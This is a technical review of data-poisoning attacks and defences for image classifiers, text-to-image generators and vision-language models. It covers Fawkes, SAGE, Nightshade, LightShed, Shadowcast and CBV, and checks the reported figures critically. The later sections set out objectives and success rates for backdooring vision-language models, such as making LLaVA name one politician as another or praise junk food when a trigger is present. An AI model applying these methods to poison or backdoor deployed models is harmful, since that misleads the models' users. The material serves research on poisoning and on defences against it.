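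Fawkes, which had more than 500,000 downloads, and LowKey are tools that alter portraits to protect people from facial recognition. The recognition systems tested compute a feature vector for a new photograph and return the name attached to the most similar stored vector. On photographs of 530 celebrities, one of these systems misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and protected people 55% to 77% of the time.

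Trainers could defeat the protection in two ways. One was to run the public tools on other people's faces and fine-tune the network on the results, after which it made no more errors on protected users than on average ones. The other was to ignore the tools and switch networks. The updated Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the network it targeted but failed against MagFace, a newer face recognition network, and LowKey failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP fine-tuned on faces. Users of the first Fawkes couldn't regain protection by upgrading, because when half of a person's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the error rate on the targeted network was only 6%.

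The dates make this evidence a little weaker than it sounds. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. These failures show that the perturbations didn't work on networks they weren't designed for, but not quite that they fail against later inventions. A test on ImageNet comes closer to showing that, because perturbations made against several leading networks of 2015 fooled other networks of that period but had little effect on much later ones.

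Unlike a model trained on unlearnable examples, the system in the main experiments stores the altered photographs but doesn't train on them. The perturbation therefore has to cause errors in a network that is already trained, as in an evasion attack, and can't act as a shortcut learned in training. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used pictures that were already aligned and cropped, and only one person at a time altered theirs.

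The newer results still mostly support the argument. Error-minimising noise, published in 2021, failed against adversarial training, contrastive learning and pretrained networks, all of which already existed at the time. Later noise withstood each of these, but it can protect only images that have not yet been released. BAIT, for example, cannot protect a photograph that went online with error-minimising noise five years earlier. The same problem appears on a small scale in the work of Wang, Ni and colleagues, where stricter pretraining by the victim weakened even the noise they had designed for frozen layers.

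BAIT works on networks with different pretraining, which shows that noise can work beyond the case it was made for. But those kinds of pretraining were available when Li and colleagues designed BAIT, so the result is weak evidence about how it would perform against future kinds.

The argument is weaker against other kinds of poisoning. Noise that protects someone's privacy has to work for as long as their face stays recognisable, but a backdoor may only have to work on the next network the victim trains.

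## Escaping notice by people and by detection software

A poisoner also fails if someone notices the altered images and throws them out. A small change in pixel values may still be visible to people, and software may detect a change that people overlook, so escaping each requires separate evidence. Many papers on poisoning measure only the size of the change, and they often call it imperceptible because it stays within a bound of 8 or 16.

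### What a limit on pixel values leaves out

The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ limits only how much any single value can change. With a bound of 8, a poisoner can brighten a whole photograph by 8 levels, which nobody would notice without the original. The same bound allows random changes of plus and minus 8, which disappear in grass but look grainy in a clear sky. The bound rules out the single-pixel attack, although one pixel in a large photograph is easy to miss. An image with a correct label can also look unnatural. Shafahi and colleagues' blended pictures were correctly labelled despite changes of up to 76 levels.

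The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the typical change instead of the largest. If $e$ is the square root of the average squared change per value, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e}$$

in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller change. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives 30.1. Turning one pixel from black to white also gives 30.1, so PSNR can't tell faint noise everywhere from one bright dot.

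The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images through a small sliding window. For matching windows $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two. The constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, keep the ratio stable in dark or flat areas. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

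Suppose a window of sky has an average pixel value of 200 and a variance of 4. Random changes of plus and minus 8 raise the variance to about 68 and lower SSIM to 0.51. In a window of grass with a variance of 900, the same noise leaves SSIM at 0.97. Brightening the sky evenly by 8 levels leaves it above 0.99. SSIM matches what people see much more closely than $\varepsilon$ does, since $\varepsilon$ is 8 in all three cases.

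Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by running both through a trained network. It rescales the features at each position to the same length, then adds up the weighted squared differences over several layers. The weights come from people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looks more like the original. Identical images score 0. LPIPS is a slightly awkward measure for poisoning, because many perturbations are designed to change a network's features without changing what people see.

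### What people notice

Researchers have rarely asked people to look for poisoned images. For *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. The researchers made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, used a different attack to poison 100 images in each set, and gave each set to three annotators. The annotators saw every image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

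The annotators caught about 90% of the poisoned images with false labels, but they missed over 86% in the five attacks that changed only pixels. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. If that rate held for these five attacks, removing every image an annotator flagged would discard about 14 poisoned images and 82 clean ones per 1,000, lowering the poisoned share only from 10% to 9.5%.

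This is good evidence that people overlook such changes in 32-by-32-pixel images, which look blurry anyway. Zeng, Pan and colleagues note that they used only one dataset and that resolution may matter.

A second study suggests that it does. Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, showed 56 photographers, digital artists and social media creators 20 sets of portraits and landscapes, each containing a clean picture and four altered versions. Participants called 98.5% of the clean pictures acceptable, but only 56.5% of those with error-minimising noise and 19.2% of those with robust error-minimising noise, at a stated bound of just 4. They were rating quality, not searching for poison, and they had the original for comparison. Still, robust error-minimising noise is clearly not imperceptible here, since participants found most pictures containing it unacceptable.

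### Editing the content instead of the pixels

Meerza and colleagues designed DiffUE to avoid this grain. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that stores an image as two codes. One is a list of 512 numbers for overall content and style, and the other holds the fine detail. A decoder rebuilds the image from both codes by removing noise step by step.

The poisoner changes only the 512 numbers. Let $E(x)$ be that list for image $x$, $s$ the code for fine detail, $G$ the decoder and $z$ the change. DiffUE solves

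$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_z\;L\big(F(G(E(x)+z,\,s),\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

with a limit on the size of $z$. This is the error-minimising objective again, except that the change passes through the decoder. As before, the poisoner alternates between training a surrogate, here a ResNet-18, and adjusting the change, with ten gradient steps each time. When the surrogate classifies over 99% of the training images correctly, the poisoner publishes the decoded pictures.

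The decoder tends to turn the change into slightly different lighting or tone. The poisoner can also steer $z$ towards a chosen edit, such as curly hair, by adding a term that rewards alignment with the edit's direction. A gender classifier trained on faces with this edit reached 51.8% accuracy, close to guessing. Such an edit is visible, but it could pass for one the owner made on purpose.

In the user study, participants accepted 98.5% of DiffUE's pictures, the same share as for clean ones. They rated the naturalness of DiffUE's pictures at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 4.90 for the originals. DiffUE also does well on the published measurements. The stable noise in the table comes from *Stable Unlearnable Example*.

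| Method | SSIM, faces | PSNR, faces | SSIM, ImageNet | PSNR, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 0.704 | 30.1 | 0.682 | 29.1 |
| Robust error-minimising | 0.561 | 29.4 | 0.389 | 23.3 |
| Stable error-minimising | 0.611 | 29.9 | 0.576 | 29.0 |
| DiffUE | 0.814 | 32.4 | 0.781 | 32.9 |

DiffUE also roughly halved the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. Meerza and colleagues don't report LPIPS.

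Five of the six PSNR figures for the three older methods are too low for their stated bound of 8. If no value changes by more than 8 levels, PSNR can't fall below 30.1, and a figure of 23.3 corresponds to a typical change of about 17 levels. The pictures evidently changed by more than the stated bound, which makes DiffUE look better by comparison. DiffUE's changes were also larger than intended. Its PSNR of 32.4 to 32.9 implies a typical change of about 6 levels, although Meerza and colleagues chose its limit so that pixel values would shift by at most 4. They checked that limit by changing only 50 of the 512 numbers.

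DiffUE seems to be a strong poison. A ResNet-18 trained on it reached 10.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.64% for clean data, and 2.11% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 82.54%. Adversarial training with a radius of 4 raised the CIFAR-10 figure only to 17.11%, and JPEG compression only to 17.22%. With a purifier based on a diffusion model, accuracy reached 33.97%, compared with about 90% for each of the three older kinds of noise.

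The victim in these tests had the same architecture as the surrogate. When the victim was a ResNet-50 instead, apparently also with adversarial training, accuracy rose from 17.11% to 20.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.92% to 9.03% on CIFAR-100. Meerza and colleagues say the effect weakens as the two architectures become less alike. They did not test transformers or whether software could detect the altered pictures.

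### Filters that look for unusual images

Most software for finding poisoned images looks for outliers. Spectral filtering, for example, runs every image in a class through a network trained on the suspect data, finds the direction in which their features vary most, and ranks the images by how far they lie along it.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues tested five such rankings by using each to pick the 100 least suspicious images in every CIFAR-10 class. When a tenth of the target class carried the *Narcissus* trigger, a random choice would be 90% clean, and spectral filtering did only slightly better at 94%. Another method reconstructed a typical image of each class from the trained network and picked the images closest to it. All 100 of its choices in the target class were poisoned. The network had learned the trigger as part of the class, so the reconstruction presumably contained it, which made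 the poisoned images look the most typical.

Mistakes like this matter because many defences need a set of clean images for comparison. One poisoned image among 100 reference images reduced a frequency-based detector's success against *BadNets* triggers from 99.95% to 3.11%.

META-SIFT, a method developed by Zeng, Pan and colleagues, searches for a split of the data in which a network trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. It weights each image, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and keeps the images most likely to be clean. They report that every selected image was clean under a wide range of attacks. The selected images provide a reference set, but most of the dataset remains unchecked.

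### Detecting unlearnable examples with a simple classifier

Outlier filters are of little use when every image carries noise, because no image is then unusual. But the noise also makes the dataset unusually easy to learn. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the data and call the dataset poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The table gives this training accuracy in per cent.

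| Training data | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, two-layer | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53 | 57.33 | 31.71 | 26.52 |
| Error-minimising, one per image | 99.99 | 99.77 | 99.37 | 83.94 |
| Error-maximising | 82.48 | 97.52 | 37.41 | 83.34 |
| Robust error-minimising | 78.49 | 99.41 | 40.25 | 89.94 |

The linear classifier fails to detect two kinds of noise on CIFAR-100, but the two-layer network detects all of them. A three-layer network would fit clean data too well to be a useful test.

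Zhu, Yu and Gao also prove that images with a random pattern of plus and minus $\varepsilon$ for each class are linearly separable with probability at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

for $N$ images of $d$ values in $C$ classes. For CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8, $d\varepsilon^2/18$ is only 0.17 and the formula gives a large negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With that many images and classes, it would need about 250,000 values per image. The experiment is more convincing. A linear classifier that used the patterns themselves as weights labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images correctly.

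The second test trains a ResNet-18 after adding half the full brightness range to every training image, or subtracting it, then measures accuracy on unshifted held-out images from the same dataset. Subtracting gave 49.08% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 but at least 97.85% with each of the six kinds of noise in the main comparison, because the network had learned the noise instead of the objects.

Both tests apply to a whole dataset and can't identify individual poisoned images. Of the five kinds of noise tried at lower shares, the brightness test flagged all five when 60% of the images carried the noise, but only one at 20%. A person who alters only their own photographs would therefore go unnoticed. The 70% threshold also works only for data that is hard for simple classifiers. A linear classifier exceeds 90% accuracy on clean handwritten digits, so a test with that threshold would flag them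 as poisoned.

### Cleaning from 22 checked images

Targeted poisoning and backdoors involve too few images to make a dataset easier to learn. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a few images that an expert has checked, including some confirmed as poisoned. For CIFAR-10, it uses two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones.

A classifier trained on 22 images would simply memorise them. SAGE therefore takes its features from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. During that training, the network has to predict an image's class from the labels of the most similar reference images, so it learns to place similar images close together. For each unchecked image, SAGE then computes

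$$\hat g=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the cosine similarity to checked image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. It discards the image if $\hat g$ is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image is equally similar to both poisoned examples, and less similar, by the same gap, to all 20 clean examples. Because the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one, the gap must be at least $\ln(10)/\tau$ for the poisoned examples to count as much as the clean ones. Han and colleagues give $\tau$ as 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another, for what appears to be the same network, so the required gap is 0.18 or 0.65. It is a little surprising that either value works, since the network was never trained to tell a clean ship from a slightly altered one.

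In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of them for each of three attacks, feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. It discarded 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. With a perturbation bound of 16, SAGE reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 95% to 5%. EPIC, a filter that drops images with isolated gradients, also reduced it to 5% but discarded about 20,000 images.

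SAGE may not have caused all of that drop. In the same test, deep k-NN, which flags images whose label differs from that of most of their neighbours, removed only 39 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the success rate fell to 10%. The network's accuracy also fell from 94.86% to 90.07%, far more than removing 225 images in total should cause, so the networks with defences were probably trained differently from the one without.

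The backdoor tests used the same training throughout and are more reliable. Each attack altered 500 images of one class. The three "Wicked" attacks select which images to alter so that the trigger is easier to learn. Activation clustering, SPECTRE and FLARE look for unusual groups or directions among a network's features. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
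|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91.20 | 4.31 | 12.35 | 4.52 | 13.10 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.70 | 89.15 | 89.59 | 6.99 | 27.20 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.83 | 93.81 | 56.08 | 10.23 | 46.20 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.72 | 93.82 | 76.13 | 7.17 | 34.00 |

FLARE has the lowest attack success rates on the three Wicked attacks, but it removed so much data that accuracy on clean images fell to between 46% and 55%. SAGE kept accuracy above 92%, although nearly half of the Wicked-Blended attacks still succeeded. In the first row, *Narcissus* succeeded 91.20% of the time with 500 images, compared with 50.1% in the Yang and colleagues comparison discussed earlier, which suggests that Yang and colleagues' test conditions put it at a disadvantage.

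Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. With 1% of the data poisoned, and annotators as accurate as those in the META-SIFT study, only about one in 65 flagged images would be poisoned. Han and colleagues assumed a careful forensic check instead, and did not test what happens if a poisoned image ends up among the clean examples.

Han and colleagues discuss attackers who know about SAGE but didn't test any such attack. An attacker can't easily target the checked images, because the victim chooses them afterwards. However, SAGE relies on poisoned images resembling each other, and an attacker could make them more varied. They expect this to weaken each poisoned image, but nobody has measured by how much.

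### Easy to learn and easy to detect

A poisoner who doesn't know the victim's architecture needs a pattern that almost any network learns quickly. A detector can also be a network, so the same pattern should be easy to detect. Results for unlearnable examples mostly support this. Autoregressive noise worked on seven architectures and is not linearly separable. It still failed the brightness test, with at least 90.96% accuracy on images that should have been unrecognisable.

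Changes that hide the noise from a simple network may also stop it from affecting the victim's network. When Zhu, Yu and Gao applied the strong augmentation used in contrastive learning, a two-layer network could fit robust error-minimising noise no better than clean data, at about 27% for both. But a ResNet-18 trained with that augmentation also stopped relying on the noise, and its accuracy on clean test images rose from 25.30% to 79.21%.

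An easily learned pattern is much easier to hide when only a few images carry it. Networks readily learn the checkerboard trigger, but 20 checkerboards among 50,000 images can raise a simple classifier's training accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points, so a detector needs some other clue, such as an image already confirmed as poisoned.

Noise added to photographs to keep companies from training on them can serve its purpose even when it is detected. If a company finds the noise and discards the photographs, the owner has got what they wanted. The owner loses only if the company removes the noise and trains on the photographs anyway.

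### Guarantees from voting

A victim can also limit the damage without detecting the poisoned images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training images into $k$ separate groups by a fixed rule, such as the remainder when the sum of an image's pixel values is divided by $k$. It trains one network on each group, and all $k$ networks vote on every test image. Adding or removing a training image affects only one group, and therefore at most one vote.

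Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The result can't change if the attacker adds or removes at most

$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+t_{c'}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

images. Ties go to the class that comes first in the list, so $t_{c'}$ is 1 if $c'$ comes before $c$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 30 of 50 networks vote "bird", 12 vote "cat" and the other eight are scattered. A tie goes to "bird" because it comes before "cat", so $\bar\rho=(30-12)/2=9$. If an attacker turns nine "bird" votes into "cat" votes, each class has 21 and "bird" still wins. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds a new image that may fall into a different group. The guarantee therefore covers four altered images.

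The guarantee holds regardless of how large or well hidden the changes are, and regardless of the networks' architecture. It also covers a test image with a backdoor trigger, as long as networks trained on clean data would have classified that image correctly. It is useless against unlearnable examples, because they poison every group.

This defense lowers accuracy because each network is trained on only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 groups, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct result for at least half of the test images against nine additions or removals, but accuracy on clean data was only 70.16%. Altering an image counts as one removal and one addition, so this guarantee covers four altered images out of 50,000, far fewer than the 20 used for the checkerboard. With 250 groups, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the number of changes to five. Handwritten digits need fewer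 examples, and 1,200 groups gave 95.85% accuracy and a guarantee against 448 changes.

ImageNet is harder: in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) shrank its images to 64 by 64 pixels and measured 52.53% accuracy for a single network, 35.92% with three groups and 18.29% with 16. With three groups, the defense can't guarantee anything against even one altered image, because that image may change two of the three votes.

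Voting can also help when there are more poisoned images than its guarantee covers. When Wang and Feizi added a black square and a false label to 32 training images, the backdoor worked 70.27% of the time on a single network and 22.51% of the time with voting across 16 groups. With 384 such images, the rates were 98.27% and 97.25%, so voting gave almost no protection.

Voting defences may not have much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of that limit, provided that it trains the most data-efficient learner available on each group of data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees by calculating how much poison it takes to change each network's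 vote, instead of assuming that one poisoned image is enough. With this method, 10 groups sometimes gave a stronger guarantee than 1,000. But the calculation covers only false labels, which a clean-label attacker doesn't use.

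## Poisoning image generators and models that combine images with text

Classifiers learn from images with labels from a fixed list, whereas text-to-image generators and vision-language models learn from images with captions. A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, produces a picture from a written prompt. A vision-language model gives a text answer to a question about a picture. By poisoning either kind of model, an attacker can change which appearance it associates with a concept, so that a generator given a prompt for a dog produces a cat, or a vision-language model identifies one politician in a photograph as another. Because the training data has no class labels, a "clean-label" attack on these models is one in which each caption fits its picture.

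The training sets are so large that poisoning even 1% of one could take millions of images. But Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that few of those images concern any one concept. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images from the web. Over 92% of the nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Even "dog" appeared with only 0.1%. An attacker who wants to corrupt one concept only has to outweigh the images related to it.

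### Nightshade

The crude way to turn dogs into cats is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues found that this takes 500 to 1,000 images, and that software which checks whether captions fit their pictures catches 89% of them. Nightshade uses pictures of dogs instead:

1. Collect captioned photographs of dogs, rank the captions by how close they are in meaning to the word "dog", and draw some at random from the top 5,000.
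2. Have a public generator make "a photo of a cat" for each one.
3. Alter each dog photograph until the generator's image encoder gives it nearly the same features as one of the generated cats.

For a dog photograph $x$ and a generated cat $x^a$, the last step minimises

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\|^2+\alpha\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}-0.07,\,0\big)$$

where $F$ is the image encoder. The second term discourages visible changes beyond an LPIPS of 0.07. Each image takes about 94 seconds on one graphics card.

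Most text-to-image generators learn from compressed features instead of pixels. An encoder compresses each training image into features, the generator learns to produce those features from the caption, and a decoder turns them back into an image. An attacker can therefore alter a photograph captioned "dog" so that the encoder gives it the features of a cat, which pairs those features with the word "dog" in the training data.

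This is feature collision again, but using generated cats greatly reduces the number of poisoned images needed. Real photographs vary so much that their effects on training partly cancel. The generated cats are typical and alike, so the poisoned images all pull the network in the same direction. Glaze, a tool that protects artists' styles from people who fine-tune a generator on their work, needed 800 images when Shan and colleagues adapted it to this task, while Nightshade needed about 100.

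They tested four generators on 121 objects and art styles. One was a small model trained from scratch on a million captioned images. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already trained and were then trained further on 100,000 clean images along with the poison. With 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. The table shows percentage success rates for 200 poisoned images, with the surrogates in rows and the victims in columns.

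| Surrogate | Small model | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 96 | 76 | 72 | 79 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87 | 87 | 78 | 86 |
| SDXL | 90 | 85 | 91 | 90 |
| DeepFloyd | 87 | 81 | 80 | 90 |

The attack transfers better than most attacks on classifiers. However, the measure of success is generous because it counts any image that a separate classifier doesn't recognise as the requested concept, even if the image doesn't show the concept the attacker chose. Clean generators produce such images less than 8% of the time. The results for DeepFloyd are also puzzling because it generates pixels directly, without the compression step that would explain why the attack works.

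The damage spreads to related words. With 200 poisoned images of one concept, SDXL failed on 94% of prompts for the closest other concepts, such as "puppy" for "dog", and on 5% for distant ones. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each also damaged unrelated pictures. It raised a standard measure of image error from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for random noise. But that takes 25,000 poisoned images, a quarter of the number of clean images in the update.

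Ordinary filters did little to stop the attack. Discarding the images with the highest training loss removed 47% of the 300 poison images, but the remaining 159 were still more than enough for the attack to work. Checking captions against images also caught 47%. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one lowered the attack's success rate by less than six percentage points, because the captioning software usually described the altered dogs as dogs, as a person would.

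### LightShed and the removal of protective perturbations

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free application for artists, who downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade, like other protective noise, can serve its purpose even when companies detect it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) weakened that argument by both detecting the perturbation and removing it.

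Their method exploits the fact that the protection tools are public. As *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains, anyone can run such a tool on clean pictures and collect pairs of images with and without the perturbation. LightShed trains an autoencoder on these pairs to ignore the content of a picture $x$ and output only an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the perturbation. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it then computes the entropy of that estimate,

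$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the estimate with value $v$. If $H$ exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and keeps $x-\hat\delta$ instead.

The estimate for a clean picture should be almost blank. If 99% of it is zero and the rest has one other value, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If it instead has four equally common values, the entropy is 2 bits.

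Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. It would therefore miss about one poisoned image in 5,000, far too few to corrupt a concept. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* adds that images cleaned by LightShed can be used for training again. A detector of this kind needs examples from the tool it is meant to defeat, so an attacker with a private method would be harder to catch. According to the LightShed project page, the developers share their code only on request and only for research.

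Nightshade's developers do not seem to have published a reply to LightShed. They did reply to IMPRESS, an earlier attempt to remove Glaze, after running the other team's code and finding several limitations (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*). That reply concerned a different tool and a different removal method, so it is not evidence for or against LightShed's results.

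Training a special detector may not be necessary. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* removes protections with general image models such as FLUX, without pairs of clean and protected pictures.

### Shadowcast

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, poisoned vision-language models. Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. They take a photograph of Biden, $x_d$, and alter it so that a vision encoder $F$ gives it the features of a photograph of Trump, $x_o$:

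$$\min_{x_p}\;\|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|,\qquad \text{no entry of } x_p-x_d \text{ larger than } \varepsilon$$

With a perturbation bound of 8, the altered photograph still looks like Biden, and its caption describes Biden. During training, however, the language model receives the features of Trump paired with text about Biden, so it later describes real photographs of Trump as Biden.

The false description can also be a whole argument. In one test, the attacker altered pictures of healthy meals to have the features of junk food, and used a language model to rewrite the captions so that they explained the meals' health benefits. The poisoned model then generated fluent text praising junk food.

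Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 3,500 clean image-text pairs plus the poison. With 30 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded over 60% of the time on the two tasks with a simple wrong label. With 50 pairs, or 1.4% of the data, it succeeded over 95% of the time for Trump and over 80% for a dashboard warning light. The model's performance on two standard tests hardly changed. One of the two persuasion tasks, describing video games as good for physical health, is weaker evidence because the clean model already described them that way for about half of the pictures.

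These rates are high because feature collision works best on frozen layers, and fine-tuning left the vision encoder frozen, as is usual for such models. In the main test, the attacker also used the victim's own encoder.

To test transfer, Xu and colleagues made the poison with the encoders of two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. The attack became weaker but generally still worked, and more poison made it stronger in every case except the junk food task with MiniGPT-v2. All three encoders are vision transformers, so this doesn't show transfer to convolutional networks.

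The poison also survived random resizing and cropping during training, even when the attacker had not prepared for them. JPEG compression defeated it in one task out of four. When the attacker included a differentiable version of JPEG in the optimisation, as some makers of unlearnable examples do, success rose in most cases. Xu and colleagues tested no defences designed to stop poisoning.

### CBV

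Shadowcast's attacker writes the captions, but *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can change only the pictures. It also adds a trigger, as in clean-label backdoors for classifiers. The poisoned model describes ordinary pictures normally but calls people dogs when the trigger is present.

The surrogate is CLIP, a pair of encoders that give a picture and a fitting caption similar feature vectors. The attack has three stages:

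1. Compute one faint pattern that, when added to any picture, makes CLIP match the picture less well to its caption. This is the trigger.
2. Find the region of a clean picture that contributes most to a classifier's decision, so that the background can stay as it is.
3. Add noise to the clean picture and let a diffusion model remove it again, while steering the result towards the features of a picture with the trigger. Keep the result only inside the chosen region.

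CBV replaces $s$, the direction in which the diffusion model moves the image at each step, with

$$s'=s+\lambda_I\nabla S_I+\lambda_T\nabla S_T$$

where $S_I$ is the similarity to the triggered picture, $S_T$ the similarity to that picture's caption, and the two $\lambda$ set their weight. (The paper's theoretical derivation ends with a minus sign before the guidance term, which would steer the image away from the trigger. The algorithm uses the plus sign.) Without the caption term, success on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 85.77% to 74.47%.

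Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and tested four vision-language models on describing pictures and answering questions about them. The figures are success rates in per cent. The last column gives the best result from five older clean-label attacks, including *Narcissus* and Sleeper Agent, for each victim.

| Victim | CBV, captions | CBV, questions | Shadowcast, captions | Best older clean-label attack, captions |
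|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.77 | 84.89 | 57.81 | 11.54 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.83 | 85.87 | 56.79 | 11.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 84.12 | 83.58 | 57.31 | 12.46 |
| InstructBLIP | 87.71 | 85.55 | 55.93 | 14.58 |

Four attacks that use false captions succeeded 88% to 95% of the time on captioning, so CBV loses little effectiveness by keeping its captions correct. LLaVA-1.5 is easy to attack because its own vision encoder is a CLIP model. Qwen-2.5-VL has a different encoder, so its similar result is better evidence of transfer. With 2% of the data poisoned, the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was about 60%.

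The backdoor also withstood four defences. Removing up to 10% of the network's neurons did not weaken it, and TIJO, a method for reconstructing the trigger, detected only about 30% of the backdoors. Two other defences mostly failed: STRIP, which checks for answers that stay the same when the input changes, and Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that produces the same answer whatever the input. These defences examine the model or its inputs at test time. Guo and colleagues didn't test compression, resizing or purification of the training images, and a perturbation created by one diffusion model might not survive processing by another.

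Guo and colleagues describe the altered pictures as nearly indistinguishable from clean ones, but the measured differences seem too large for that. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is about 24 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 16 levels per value on a 0–255 scale, and LPIPS is around 0.25, more than three times Nightshade's limit. The pictures may still look natural to someone who doesn't have the originals, but Guo and colleagues did not ask people to judge them.

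### InvLBA and generated training data

People with few training images sometimes use a generator to make more. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls this step. The victim is an ordinary classifier trained on both the real and generated images.

Triggers that change pixels worked poorly on generated images. COMBAT's average success rate over six datasets fell from 22.70% to 7.86% when generated images were added to the training set. Xiang and colleagues therefore put the trigger, called InvLBA, in the generator's latent space, the compressed features from which it produces a picture. (DiffUE changes such features too, but to make images unlearnable.) Stable Diffusion encodes a real image, adds noise and removes it over 50 steps to produce a variant. At step 15, the attacker changes the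 features $z$ to

$$z'=(1+w)\,z+b$$

For example, with $w=0.1$ and $b=0.3$, a value of 2 becomes 2.5. The attacker learns $w$ and $b$ once, by adjusting them until a surrogate classifier assigns the resulting pictures to the target class. The attacker also limits how much any feature can change. The remaining steps turn the changed features into a natural-looking picture. The generator's parameters don't change, so the trigger appears only in the pictures the attacker chooses to alter.

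In the main tests, the generator made four variants of every real image, and the attacker poisoned 20% of one class. With 100 real images per class, that is about 100 of the class's 500 images, or 2% of a ten-class dataset. The table gives percentage success rates with a ResNet-18 surrogate. The last column shows the effect of DataElixir, which purifies the training images with a diffusion model.

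| Dataset | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | Vision transformer | ResNet-18, purified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reduced | 98.27 | 74.09 | 76.44 | 84.91 | 78.28 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 72.44 | 70.33 | 84.22 | 50.00 | 51.20 |
| CelebA faces, reduced | 97.56 | 76.33 | 91.11 | 98.19 | 81.50 |

The transformer was no harder to attack than the convolutional networks on two of the three datasets, unlike with the checkerboard. The attack's success rate was lower on datasets with more classes, falling to 39.91% on the one with 196 kinds of car. Neural Cleanse did not detect the attack.

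Part of this success may not be due to the poisoning. The attacker optimises the trigger to make an already trained surrogate choose the target class, so the trigger may have the same effect on other clean networks, as in an evasion attack. Xiang and colleagues don't report how often a classifier trained without the poison gives the attacker's label to triggered images.

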